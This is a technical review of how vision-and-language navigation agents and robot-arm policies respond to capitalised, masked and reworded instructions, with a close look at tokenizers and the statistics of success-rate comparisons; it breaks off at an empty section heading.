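# Sensitivity of Instruction-Following Robots and Embodied Agents to Capitalisation, Masking and Rewording

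## Instruction-following agents and what counts as a change of wording

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body, that perceives a scene and acts in it. With many such agents, a person types a request in ordinary language, and a trained model, called the policy, maps the request and the agent's observations to actions. People word the same request in many ways, and a policy that succeeds with one wording may fail with another. To measure this, researchers make a controlled change to an instruction, called a perturbation, and count how often the agent still succeeds. The change may be as small as a capital letter or as large as a whole new sentence. Often it affects only the instruction's surface form (its letters, words and sentence structure) and not the result the person wants. Sometimes it changes that result too, and the agent should then act differently.

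### A route and a stove

Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) is the task of reaching a place by following a written route description. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, defined the task and built its first dataset from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. In one example, the agent must "Go up the stairs and turn right", then pass the bathroom and stop by the bed. At every step, the policy receives the instruction and a new camera image and picks an action. Early agents moved between fixed viewpoints a little over two metres apart. Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, removed the viewpoints and gave the agent four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, or stop.

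A rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task, succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop within 3 m of the goal. An agent that walks past the bed and out of the far door has failed. Anderson and colleagues did not score the path taken because many instructions do not specify one. People who followed the same instructions in the same simulator succeeded 86.4% of the time, so the wording is usually good enough to act on.

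Robot arms get shorter instructions than navigation agents. Given "turn on the stove", an arm has to find the stove among the other objects, reach it and switch it on. The policy controlling the arm is now often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes in camera images, joint and gripper readings, and the instruction, and outputs a stream of small movements. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of simulated arm tasks, scores each rollout with true-or-false conditions on the objects, such as whether a drawer is open or a bowl is on a plate. The rollout ends in success once every condition holds, so the arm, unlike the navigation agent, need not declare that it has finished.

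Several recent navigation agents are VLAs, since VLN is a task and VLA is a kind of model. Navigation agents' scores, like the robot arm's, depend on where things end up. They don't measure whether the instruction affected that result.

### Three kinds of edit

Whether a drop in success after an edit is a fault in the agent depends on how the edit changed the request.

| Edit | Route | Stove | What a good agent does |
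|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | "Go up the STAIRS and turn RIGHT" | "Switch on the stove" | Reaches the same result as before |
| Removes words | "Go up ___ stairs ___ turn right" | "Turn ___ the stove" | Depends on what the lost words carried |
| Changes the meaning | "Go up the stairs and turn left" | "Turn off the stove" | Something different |

Changing capitalisation is the clearest example of an edit that keeps the meaning. The first VLN agent could not have reacted to such a change, because Anderson and colleagues converted every sentence to lower case before the model read it. They also filtered out words that occurred fewer than five times, so a rare synonym would have been lost. Whether a current agent can react to capitals depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that a model reads.

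Synonyms and new sentence structures are slightly less clear cases of a change of wording. A paraphrase is a reworded instruction that asks for the same result, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote thousands of them for robot-arm tasks in *LIBERO-Para*. "Turn on the hob" and "Could you turn on the stove?" plainly qualify. The paraphrases also include "Is the stove heating up?", which a cook might take as a request but a visitor might answer with yes or no. A robot's failure on that sentence is weaker evidence of a defect than a failure on "Turn on the hob", since a reasonable listener could also have hesitated.

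The right response to the second kind of edit, removal, depends on which word is removed. Researchers usually remove a word by masking it, which means replacing it with a blank placeholder. Masking "the" in "turn on the stove" loses nothing, but masking "on" leaves it unclear whether to turn the stove on or off. Both are function words, the small words that mainly carry grammar, so a word's grammatical class does not determine how much it matters. "Into" and "out of" are also function words, and swapping them in a route description sends the agent through the door the wrong way.

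The effect of a missing word also depends on the rest of the text. Anderson and colleagues noticed that their writers occasionally confused left and right, and that a reader could recover from the mistake when the instruction mentioned enough visible things. Similarly, "Turn ___ and stop by the bed" is still usable if only one doorway leads to a bed. Interpreting an agent's performance therefore requires checking which words are missing, since an agent that succeeds may have made good use of the remaining words, and one that fails may have lost information it needed.

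*Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Taioli, Rosa and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest navigation example of the third kind. Taioli, Rosa and colleagues took correct route instructions and inserted the mistakes people make when they give directions from memory. A direction error swaps a word for its opposite, such as "left" for "right". An object error replaces an object with another likely to be in the same room, such as a chair with a sofa. A room error replaces a room with a neighbouring one, such as a bedroom with a bathroom. In their opening example, the agent should leave a bathroom, go right, and turn left at a big clock. When "right" was changed to "left", the agent stopped in the wrong place, even though it had never passed a clock.

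Taioli and colleagues then ran BEVBert, the leading navigation policy at the time, on matched sets of correct and altered instructions. Swapping one direction word, in instructions averaging about 32 tokens, cut the success rate by 18.64%. Swapping one object cut it by 8.47%, swapping one room cut it by 6.66%, and all three errors together cut it by 30.64%. They call these relative decreases, but their formula subtracts one success rate from the other, so it is safer to compare these figures with each other than with drops reported in other work.

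Taioli and colleagues read these drops as fragility, but I think that is only partly right if the agent is judged on how well it follows instructions. The goal stayed where the original instruction had put it, so an agent that followed the word "left" literally would fail every time.

Such a drop shows at least that the word affected the agent's decisions. We may want a robot to do more than obey literally, for instance to notice that the clock is missing and ask about it, but that also requires it to react to the change. The smaller drop for objects is harder to interpret. The rest of the instruction may have made up for the wrong noun, or the policy may have barely used the noun, and the success rate does not show which.

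Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *NavBind* that a swapped word may describe a route that does not exist in the building, and that the altered instructions come with no correct path. A change in behaviour therefore does not prove that the agent followed the new wording. *NavBind* instead uses 3,252 forks where two routes are both possible. It holds the agent's position and history fixed, changes only the remaining part of the instruction, and checks whether each version makes the actions for its own branch more likely. Uni-NaVid, a navigation VLA that works from video, passed for both branches at 29.15% of the forks, where chance would give 25%. StreamVLN passed at 80.38%, which shows that the test can be passed. Of the four models compared, Uni-NaVid nevertheless had the highest reported success rate on one of the standard navigation datasets.

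### NavTrust: long routes, five corruptions

Much of the evidence on navigation comes from the benchmark *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, March 2026). *NavTrust* corrupts navigation agents' camera images, depth readings and instructions, one at a time, and compares each corrupted run with its clean counterpart. The routes come from parts of two datasets and are in buildings that the agents did not see in training.

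The Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset of Anderson and colleagues contains 21,567 instructions, three for each path, with an average length of 29 words. The writers worked separately, so the dataset already contains natural rewording. For example, a second instruction for the path with the stairs and the bed begins "Walk all the way up the stairs". Training on R2R therefore exposes an agent to several descriptions of the same path.

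*Room-Across-Room* (RxR) is longer and harder than R2R. Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) asked people to speak instructions as they moved through a building and then transcribe them, which yielded 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. The English ones average 101 words. Many of those words describe the surroundings rather than give orders ("you are in the balcony area"), so a change of wording can remove more information, but the agent also has more left to use. Ku and colleagues also wanted to prevent agents from doing well on habit while mostly ignoring the language. An agent could do this in R2R because every path is the shortest way from start to goal and path lengths vary little. In RxR, 44.5% of the paths are not the shortest. Jiang and colleagues focus on the English instructions in their main RxR tests because the language model they chose for rewriting does not support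 Telugu, but their separate comparison of ETPNav and Uni-NaVid also covers Hindi and Telugu.

Three of their agents follow written routes:

- ETPNav, which An, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ETPNav*, describe as a planner with a map. At each decision it receives 12 colour and 12 depth images from all around, predicts which nearby points it could reach, and adds them to the map. A transformer (a neural network that weighs every part of its input against every other) compares the map with the instruction and chooses a path, and a separate controller drives the agent along it.
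- NaVid, a video-based vision-language model that plans the next step without a map or depth sensor.
- Uni-NaVid, which also works without map or depth and handles several navigation tasks with one model.

The instruction corruptions are capitalising important words, masking words judged non-essential, rewriting the instruction in four tones (friendly, novice, professional and formal), putting misleading phrases before the instruction, and putting them in the model's system prompt.

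Capitalisation and changes of tone are meant to keep the meaning, while masking removes words. The two kinds of misleading phrase are attacks that add text, and they are more relevant to security than to wording. None of the five changes gives the agent a different route to follow, so NavTrust can show that an agent is unstable but not that a stable agent is using the instructions. The rewrites also need some caution because a language model, Llama 3.1, produced them. A hundred-word route has many places where the model could drop a turn or make a landmark vague, which would change the meaning.

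### LIBERO: short orders, one sentence per task

The robot-arm evidence rests largely on LIBERO. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, which explains some features that are awkward for a test of language. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm, and it sorts them into suites:

- LIBERO-Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, where two identical bowls differ only in their location.
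- LIBERO-Object: pick up one particular object and place it, with a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: the same objects in the same places, with a different goal in each task.
- LIBERO-100: a mixture, which Liu and colleagues split into 90 short tasks and 10 long ones (LIBERO-Long).

Recent papers, including *Chain of World* (2026), commonly report results on the LIBERO suites Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each suite has ten tasks, so together they use about forty instructions. The instructions, which Liu and colleagues generated from templates, are also very alike. For example, the LIBERO-Object list in *TGRPO* (2025) includes "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and the other instructions change only the noun, to milk, butter, tomato sauce and so on.

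The standard LIBERO test reuses the training sentences. As Kim and colleagues point out, a policy fine-tuned (trained further on a small, task-specific dataset) with "turn on the stove" is evaluated with exactly the same sentence. Only the scene changes. A high LIBERO score is therefore good evidence about vision and movement, but almost none about rewording. LIBERO gives a policy one sentence per task, which is far less variety than in R2R, where an agent sees three people's descriptions of each path.

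On the original LIBERO benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared policies given a language model's encoding of the full task description with policies given an encoding of only the task ID. The full descriptions did not improve performance. These policies were small and predate current VLAs, so the finding does not carry over directly, but it shows that a policy can use a LIBERO instruction simply as a label for the task.

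All ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal start from the same scene, with the same stove, bowl and drawers in the same places, so a policy can identify the task only from the instruction. In a suite where the layout differs between tasks, a policy might recognise the task from the image without using the text. Kim and colleagues therefore built their paraphrases on LIBERO-Goal. They changed only the instruction and kept every paraphrase out of training, so a failure on a paraphrase must come from the change in wording.

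### Scoring the damage

Both test beds begin from the success rate (SR), the percentage of rollouts that reach the goal:

SR = 100 × (successful rollouts ÷ all rollouts)

This report gives differences between two rates in percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 38% is 12 points. Small differences may be due to chance. With 100 rollouts and a true rate of 50%, the measured SR is typically off by about 5 points in either direction.

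To compare agents that start from different levels, Jiang and colleagues use a performance retention score (PRS), the average fraction of its clean score that an agent keeps. If SR₀ is the success rate on clean instructions and SR₁ to SR_K are the rates under K different perturbations, then

PRS = (SR₁/SR₀ + SR₂/SR₀ + … + SR_K/SR₀) ÷ K

Take an invented agent with a clean SR of 50. Suppose it scores 49 with capital letters, 38 with some words masked and 20 after a formal rewrite. The three fractions are 0.98, 0.76 and 0.40, and

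PRS = (0.98 + 0.76 + 0.40) ÷ 3 = 0.71

The agent keeps about 71% of its performance on average, but this average doesn't show that capitalisation did almost no harm while the rewrite lowered its score by 30 points. A second agent with the same clean score and perturbed rates of 36, 36 and 35 also gets 0.71. It loses a moderate amount under every change to the sentence, so it would presumably need a different fix.

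The average also depends on which perturbations are included. Adding two more capitalisation tests to the first agent's suite, each with an SR of 49, would raise its PRS to 0.82 without any change in the agent. PRS values are comparable only if they come from the same set of perturbations.

A high PRS also does not mean that an agent performs well. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on clean instructions and under every perturbation has a perfect score of 1, but it does worse than the first agent in two of the three perturbed conditions and only matches it in the third. Jiang and colleagues therefore report absolute success rates alongside PRS, and they warn that the score loses its meaning for agents with very low success rates. An agent that ignores its instructions would also score about 1, because editing them would not affect its behaviour.

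## How a tokenizer turns an instruction into model input

An agent can also keep its full score because its software undid the edit before the model received the instruction. The software cleans up the text, splits it into tokens, replaces each token with a number and converts the numbers to vectors. The clean-up can convert a capital letter to lower case, but a capital that remains can cause a word to be split into several tokens instead of one. The same edit can therefore greatly change the input to one agent's model without affecting another's.

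### From letters to vectors

The tokenizer first cleans up the text. It may trim spaces, strip accents or convert every letter to lower case. BERT, a text encoder whose relatives appear in many navigation agents, comes in cased and uncased versions. A published settings file for the uncased version, *tokenizer config*, has lower-casing switched on. Lower-casing turns "Turn LEFT" and "turn left" into the same string, so the difference is lost to every later step in the pipeline.

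The simplest way to split the cleaned text is to keep a list of whole words. The *VLN-CE Dataset*, which adapts the R2R routes for agents that move in small steps, has a list of 2,504 entries and a single number for every word not on it. If neither "hob" nor "ottoman" is listed, an agent using the list receives the same number for both.

Current tokenizers mostly work with pieces of words, so they can build an unfamiliar word from smaller pieces where the older method would have lost it. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, and an unaccented English letter takes one byte. The training program repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text and makes that pair a new token. To split a new sentence, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the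 same order. Common words end up as one token, while rare words stay in fragments.

The tokenizer then replaces each piece with a number, its ID. In an example from the documentation of PaddleNLP, a language-processing library, a tokenizer with an uncased BERT vocabulary converts "He was a puppeteer" to 101, 2002, 2001, 1037, 13997, 11510, 102. The four words produce seven numbers because the first and last numbers mark the start and end of the text, and "puppeteer" is split into two pieces.

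The size of an ID means nothing. It only selects a row in a table of vectors that the model learned in training. In ETPNav, An and colleagues add two more vectors to that row, so the input for the token at position i is

x(i) = E(ID of token i) + P(i) + S

where E is the learned table, P(i) encodes the position in the sentence and S marks the input as text. Nine transformer layers then combine these vectors, each 768 numbers long, before the agent compares the instruction with its map.

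### One token or three

A hypothetical tokenizer has learned only four merges, in this order: l + e gives "le", f + t gives "ft", le + ft gives "left", and E + F gives "EF". Its training text often contained "left" but hardly ever "LEFT".

| Typed | Pieces | IDs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 7 |
| Left | L, e, ft | 31, 24, 6 |
| LEFT | L, EF, T | 31, 8, 39 |

The tokenizer treats "L" and "l" as unrelated characters, so the merges that build "left" never apply to "LEFT". The only merge that applies is E + F. The model therefore receives three token IDs (31, 8, 39) instead of one (7), and nothing in these IDs indicates that they spell the same word as 7. Every later word also moves two positions along, which changes its position vector.

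If the agent still turns left, the model must have learned from other text that both sequences mean the same direction. Many models do learn such links. *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) examined how BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT represent search queries when they also predict related tokens for each query. Without lower-casing, the two models mapped capitalised input tokens to lower-case output tokens more often than to capitalised ones. They mapped only about 0.2% of lower-case input tokens to capitalised ones. This evidence comes from search engines, and a policy fine-tuned on a few dozen robot instructions, all typed in one style, may or may not keep the link.

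With real tokenizers, capitals do not always lengthen the input. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention is Case-Sensitive* that changing case can occasionally alter the number of tokens, depending on the tokenizer. If the vocabulary contains the capitalised word as a single piece, the edit only swaps one ID for another.

### Which agents receive the capitals

ETPNav may respond to capitals differently on its two datasets. An and colleagues start the R2R version from LXMERT, an image-and-text model related to BERT, and the multilingual RxR version from RoBERTa. They do not mention letter case when describing the configuration, but LXMERT's standard release is uncased, while RoBERTa's vocabulary keeps capitals. If they kept those defaults, the model receives capitals from RxR instructions but not from R2R ones. A steady score on capitalised R2R instructions would then not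 be evidence of understanding. On RxR, it would show that the model had either learned to treat capitalised and lowercase words alike or made little use of the words.

Jiang and colleagues do not name any agent's tokenizer or say whether any pipeline lower-cases its input. They report that capitals changed success on RxR by only 1 or 2 points for ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid, and they attribute this to the agents' extensive language pretraining. ETPNav always picks the place with the highest score, so identical token IDs should produce the same route and the same success rate, unless the simulator or hardware adds randomness. A one-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the capitals reached the model.

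The evidence from robot arms is much stronger. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, studied two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, and found that changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points, though they do not say in which model. They ran each wording at least 50 times, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Lower-casing would have made the two sentences identical, so the pipeline must pass capitals on to the model.

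Watts and Cui interpret the result as sensitivity to tokens and not just to words. That is plausible, but they do not describe either model's tokenizer. The capital may have split the word differently, or it may have replaced a single token with a rarer one that the robot data never linked to a can. Printing the token IDs for both spellings would show which happened.

Before any capitalisation test, it is worth running both wordings through the agent's own input code and comparing the two lists of IDs. If the lists match, there is no point in running the rollouts, and the benchmark should not count the pair as evidence of robustness.

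### A blank that is not the same blank

Masking raises a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues replaced the chosen words with the symbol [MASK], which has its own ID in BERT's vocabulary. According to the PaddleNLP documentation, the symbol is used in pretraining, where the model has to predict the original word.

Before An and colleagues taught ETPNav to navigate, they gave it further training on masked text by hiding random words in route instructions and having it recover them with the help of the map. Filling the gap in "turn left at the ___" from a picture of a clock is similar to what a masking test requires, but this exercise trained ETPNav only to name the missing word. A separate exercise trained it to choose the next place on the route. ETPNav may also have been trained with far fewer words hidden at once than in a masking test. An and colleagues do not give their rate, but in BERT's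 pretraining the model had to recover only 15% of the tokens, while Jiang and colleagues increased masking to 50% and then 100% of the words they had judged non-essential.

The tokenizer also assigns the reserved ID only if the mask symbol is spelled exactly right. The RxR version of ETPNav uses RoBERTa, whose mask symbol is `<mask>`, so `[MASK]` would be processed as ordinary text unless the test code converted it. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether their code did.

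NaVid and Uni-NaVid build on large language models, which mostly learn by predicting the next token and don't need a mask symbol. If a BPE tokenizer has no reserved entry for "[MASK]", it applies its ordinary merges and splits the string into a bracket, one or more pieces of "MASK", and another bracket. If "the" and "and" are masked in "Go up the stairs and turn right", a BERT-type encoder receives seven tokens for the seven words, including two mask tokens of the kind used in its pretraining. A tokenizer that cuts each mask into three pieces and leaves the other words whole produces eleven tokens, six of which are fragments of the mask symbol.

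The language model may still interpret the instruction correctly, since web text about BERT contains the mask symbol and a reader can guess what it stands for. But the researcher has removed two words and inserted six odd tokens, so if the agent fails, the cause may be either change. Adding a second condition in which the words are simply deleted would separate the two effects. It would also be closer to how people write to robots, since they don't type mask symbols.

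This difference makes it hard to rank agents by their masking scores. ETPNav still lost more performance than NaVid and Uni-NaVid at 50% masking on RxR, so any benefit from its training on masked text was too small to prevent the larger drop.

### Edits that get lost, and settings that do not match

The VLN-CE dataset stores each route's instruction twice, as text and as a list of token IDs. Some versions of the data for BERT-based agents store BERT's IDs in the same field. If a researcher edits only the text, the agent may still read the old IDs, in which case its score will not change. In Jiang and colleagues' masking tests, success fell steeply, so the masks must have reached the agents. An unchanged score would not show whether an edit had reached the agent.

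A mismatch between the model and its clean-up can produce the opposite error, a false sensitivity. A comment in *bert_tokenizer.py*, a copy of BERT's tokenizer code, warns that the user supplies the lower-casing setting and that no explicit check compares it with the model. The code does try to infer the right setting from the model's file name, but it skips this check without a warning if the name does not fit the expected pattern, as may well happen with a fine-tuned navigation model. If someone loaded an uncased model with lower-casing switched off, "LEFT" would become the symbol for an unknown word, because the model's vocabulary has no capital letters. The agent would then miss the turn because of the wrong setting, regardless of what its model had learned about language.

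Spaces also affect the tokens. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the token for "cat" includes the space before it, so "cat" at the very start of a text and "cat" after a space can have different IDs. Policies usually place the user's request inside a fixed template, and a stray space or missing line break at the end of the template changes the tokens right before the model starts its output. This fault could easily arise when the training program and the program on the robot build the template separately. It would look like sensitivity to wording even though the user's words hadn't changed, and comparing token IDs would also reveal it.

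### Can models read words in unusual pieces?

Capitalising a word changes both its characters and how the tokenizer splits it. Zheng and colleagues isolated the effect of the split by keeping the text identical and splitting it differently, first at random and then into single characters. This produced token sequences that were not in the models' training data. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned language models, which are models trained further on requests and good responses, on 20 benchmarks. They measured the share of normal performance that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

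| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Results varied widely around the averages. On a set of hard school science questions, splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.6 points and OLMo's by 44.6, from 77.0%. Finer splits generally lowered accuracy more, but a non-standard split can sometimes improve it. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers from the right, Llama's accuracy in addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

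These results make it unlikely that a few fragmented words alone would disable a strong language model. All three models kept more of their performance when they wrote a free answer than when they had to pick an option at once, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models' own output, which was split into tokens normally, helped them recover. The results are therefore less reassuring about robots whose policies output movements directly, because those policies produce no such text.

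Training history mattered even more. Zheng and colleagues also gave single-character input to base models, which have no instruction tuning, and the replies degenerated into misspelled repetition. At best, 31.7% of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. The base models apparently processed much of the request correctly but treated the odd splits as spelling mistakes and reproduced them. Instruction tuning removed the problem, chiefly because it separates the request and the reply into two turns of a conversation. A policy that outputs movements has no spelling to imitate, so it might avoid this failure, but fine-tuning on robot data could weaken what instruction tuning had added. The text-only experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

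They also do not measure real misspellings, in which the letters themselves are wrong. Watts and Cui kept the typing errors in the 363 distinct requests they collected from people. π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time on those requests and 26.0% of the time on requests written by a model. The two sets differ in much more than spelling, so the gap cannot be attributed to typos.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) also holds the text constant while varying the split, and reports that robustness differs by language. Uni-NaVid reached 59% on American English instructions from RxR but only 12% on Hindi and 11% on Telugu, while ETPNav stayed between 54% and 60% in all three. Jiang and colleagues point to training, since ETPNav learned from all three languages and Uni-NaVid mostly from English. That is probably the main reason, but a tokenizer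 built largely on English text would also cut Hindi and Telugu into many more pieces, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

### What capitals do to text models

Dillitzer and colleagues tested the effect of letter case on 13 models, nine that handle only text and four that also take images. They changed the case of the passage that contained the correct answer, of the text around it, or of both, and measured accuracy and attention, the weight that a model's layers give to each part of the input. Putting the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.85 points, and the largest gain for any model was 8.95 points. Alternating capitals, as in "wRoNg", drew more attention to the answer than full capitals did but lowered accuracy, by as much as 13.96 points in Llama-3.1-8B. For text models that reason at length before they answer, accuracy typically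 changed by less than half a point.

One caveat to the gains is that the experimenters knew the answer and highlighted it. A person instructing a robot can do this only by stressing the words that matter. Jiang and colleagues capitalised nouns, verbs and other important words throughout the route description, so far more of the text stood out and each word stood out less.

Dillitzer and colleagues also argue that the effect does not come from the tokenizer, because it appeared in every text model without a reasoning phase, across three families of tokenizer. This conclusion seems premature, because all three families build their tokens from common strings and are likely to break up alternating capitals. The result rules out a quirk of one tokenizer, but not a cause that all three share. Zheng and colleagues' results fit a shared cause at least in part, since finer splits hurt performance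 even when the case did not change.

Tests with images are more relevant to robots, because VLAs build on models that process images. Dillitzer and colleagues changed the case of an object's name in a description but kept the image the same. Unusual case reduced the share of attention that went to the image by about 12% on average, and the worst capitalisation pattern reduced it by almost 44% in one small reasoning model. Within the image, slightly more attention went to the named object. If a robot arm has to find a bowl, the reduced attention to the image could make it less accurate, or the extra focus on the bowl could help. The earlier result with alternating capitals showed that more attention does not necessarily mean a better answer.

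### Is the tokenizer to blame for ETPNav's losses?

ETPNav's performance dropped more than NaVid's and Uni-NaVid's when the instructions changed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ETPNav's tokenizer breaks rare synonyms into pieces that the planner never learned to connect with places. They also mention ETPNav's smaller text encoder and the narrow range of instruction styles in its training.

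No experiment in *NavTrust* separates these causes. A formal rewrite changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the way words are split into tokens all at once, and perhaps sometimes the route itself. The three agents also differ in size, sensors, training data and planning method. A test based on Zheng and colleagues' design could isolate the effect of the split by running the same routes with the original instructions, but with their words forced into smaller pieces. If ETPNav then failed about as often as it does on formal rewrites, that would strongly support the tokenizer explanation. If it lost only a few points, the unfamiliar words and sentence structures would be the more likely cause, and a different tokenizer would help little.

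## Capital letters and other forms of emphasis

Capitalisation partly tests the tokenizer explanation, because it can change many of an instruction's tokens without changing its words. Jiang and colleagues chose which words to capitalise using spaCy, a library that labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Choosing words by these labels might turn "Go up the stairs and turn right" into "GO UP the STAIRS and TURN RIGHT", leaving only "the" and "and" in lower case. The test therefore mainly shows whether an agent can still read the words, not whether it gives extra weight to a stressed one.

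On English RxR routes in unfamiliar buildings, success changed by −1 point for ETPNav, +2 for NaVid and +1 for Uni-NaVid. The agents completed about as many routes as before, but this does not establish Jiang and colleagues' claim that all three interpret instructions correctly regardless of case.

### What a change of one or two points can mean

Jiang and colleagues do not give the number of rollouts behind each rate, and the meaning of a small change depends on it. Suppose an agent has a true success rate p (as a fraction) with both wordings, and researchers run each wording n times, independently. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is then

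SE = 100 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n) points

At p = 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two wordings is about 7 points with 100 rollouts per wording and 2.2 points with 1,000. A difference usually has to reach about two standard errors before chance is an unlikely explanation, so a 2-point change would be unremarkable in either case. It would take about 4,800 rollouts per wording for a 2-point change to reach that threshold. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, because a reported change of 1 point could be anything from 0 to 2 if the published rates are rounded to whole points.

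Researchers can usually do better by running both wordings on the same routes, so that a hard route is hard for both. What matters then is how many routes end differently. If a is the share of routes that the agent completes only with capitals and b is the share that it completes only with the original text, then

change = 100 × (a − b) points

SE = 100 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) ÷ n) points

Here are two invented results, each from 1,000 routes:

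| Completed only with capitals | Completed only with the original | Change in SR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | +2 points | 0.8 points |
| 260 | 240 | +2 points | 2.2 points |

The small gain is probably real if 60 outcomes changed, but it could easily be chance if 500 did, which is half of the routes. If the agent and simulator are deterministic, 500 changes show that the agent is very sensitive to capitals, even though its success rate hardly moved. Otherwise, some outcomes would change anyway, and the researchers would need to run the original wording twice to find out how many.

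NavTrust's paired rollouts would allow such a count, but Jiang and colleagues report only the overall change for capitals. Their result still makes a large average loss unlikely. With only 100 independent rollouts, a true loss of 10 points could go undetected in any one of the three figures, but it is unlikely to go undetected in all three.

### "Pepsi" and "pepsi"

Watts and Cui measured a far larger effect, a 44-point gain, when they changed "Pepsi" to "pepsi". They do not name the task, but the model was probably π0, because their rules for rewording π0's instructions include one about "coke", "cola" and "soda", while their examples for π0.5 concern stoves, plates and verbs such as "grab". They tested π0 in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces real robot test setups, on tabletop tasks such as "put carrot on plate".

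For π0, Watts and Cui usually ran each wording 72 times, with three attempts at each of 24 arrangements of the objects. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be at most 8.3 points, and the 44-point gap would be more than five standard errors. But attempts at the same arrangement may largely repeat one another. If they always ended the same way, there would in effect be only 24 attempts per wording, and the standard error could rise to 14.4 points, which would still make the gap about three standard errors. If the model was instead π0.5, with 50 attempts per wording, the gap would be more than four standard errors.

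The capital letter almost certainly made a difference, but the size of the effect is less certain. Watts and Cui were looking for large effects, and effects selected for their size tend to shrink in repeat experiments.

"Pepsi" is also the correct spelling, so a person who types the brand name properly gets the worse result. Watts and Cui give the name as an example of one that the robot's training data never contained, so that data can't have taught the model to prefer "pepsi". The model must have learned what the word means before its robot training. Perhaps fine-tuning on instructions typed mostly in lower case, like the examples Watts and Cui quote, made the model worse at using capitalised words in general. If so, "put Carrot on plate" should also do worse than "put carrot on plate", which would be easy to test.

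If the model was π0, training on varied wording did not prevent the problem. That version of π0 had already been fine-tuned on several phrasings of each task to make it less sensitive to language. Watts and Cui do not say whether those phrasings also varied in capitalisation.

### Why one test found almost nothing and the other 44 points

A plausible explanation for the contrast is that Jiang and colleagues averaged over many routes, while Watts and Cui picked out one striking case. The number of changed letters cannot explain it, since Jiang and colleagues changed far more of them. Suppose that lower-casing the object's name in ten arm tasks raises success by 44 points in one task and lowers it by 5 points in each of the others. The average change is −0.1 points. A benchmark that reported only the average would show almost no effect, while a search for large effects would find the 44-point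 gain, and both results would be correct.

Instruction length probably matters too. A long RxR route description often mentions several landmarks, so an agent that fails to recognise "SOFA" may still find its way by the stairs and the bed. An order to a robot arm may name the object only once, and if the model cannot connect that name to the can on the table, the rest of the sentence is little help.

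Navigation also tolerates more error at the end of the task. An agent can misjudge a landmark and still succeed by stopping within 3 m of the goal, whereas an arm has to grasp one object and put it in the right place. Small changes in how the model processes a word may therefore affect both kinds of robot but cause failures mostly in the arm.

Differences in text clean-up might also contribute, but this is less likely on RxR, where ETPNav starts from a text encoder that normally keeps capitals.

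None of these explanations has been tested directly. One experiment could address two of them by running the forty or so standard LIBERO instructions in lower case, with a capital on the object's name, and entirely in capitals, and reporting the results for each task separately. If results hardly changed on most tasks but changed a great deal on a few, the contrast between arms and navigation agents would come mainly from averaging. If results on most tasks changed by tens of points, arms would be more sensitive to capitals than navigation agents, and the next experiments could vary instruction length and the precision the task requires.

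### Do the capitals support the tokenizer explanation?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their success rates are consistent with tokenization artefacts playing a major role, and they list masking and capitalisation as examples. Their capitalisation result does not support this. Success rates hardly changed, even though the capitals would have changed many tokens if they reached the models. If the capitals never reached the models, the test has no bearing on the claim. Masking did cause large losses, but it also removes words, which could itself explain them.

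Jiang and colleagues also suggest that ETPNav has a rigid vocabulary and replaces any word outside it with a single "unknown" symbol, which erases the word's meaning. The capitalisation test makes this doubtful as well. If the vocabulary distinguished capitals and lacked "STAIRS", "TURN" and "RIGHT", a capitalised route would reach the model as a string of unknown symbols with an occasional "the" or "and", and ETPNav would get lost. In the test, its score fell by only one point.

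That result could fit with a fixed vocabulary if the software lower-cased the words before looking them up, if the vocabulary contained the capitalised forms, or if the tokenizer built unfamiliar words from smaller pieces. RoBERTa, the encoder used in the RxR version of ETPNav, has a tokenizer of the last kind. If ETPNav kept that tokenizer, rare synonyms would not have become unknown symbols either, and its loss of 37 to 40 points on professional and formal rewrites would need another explanation.

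In that case, the capitals would also be modest evidence that the tokenizer's splits did not cause ETPNav's losses on the rewrites. ETPNav would have handled familiar words split into less familiar pieces, so the rewrites' new vocabulary and sentence structure would be the likelier cause. But RoBERTa had probably seen many common words in capitals during pretraining, and far fewer examples of some rare synonyms. Without a test that varies only the tokenizer, we can't tell how much it contributes.

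### Typing errors, stray symbols and repetition

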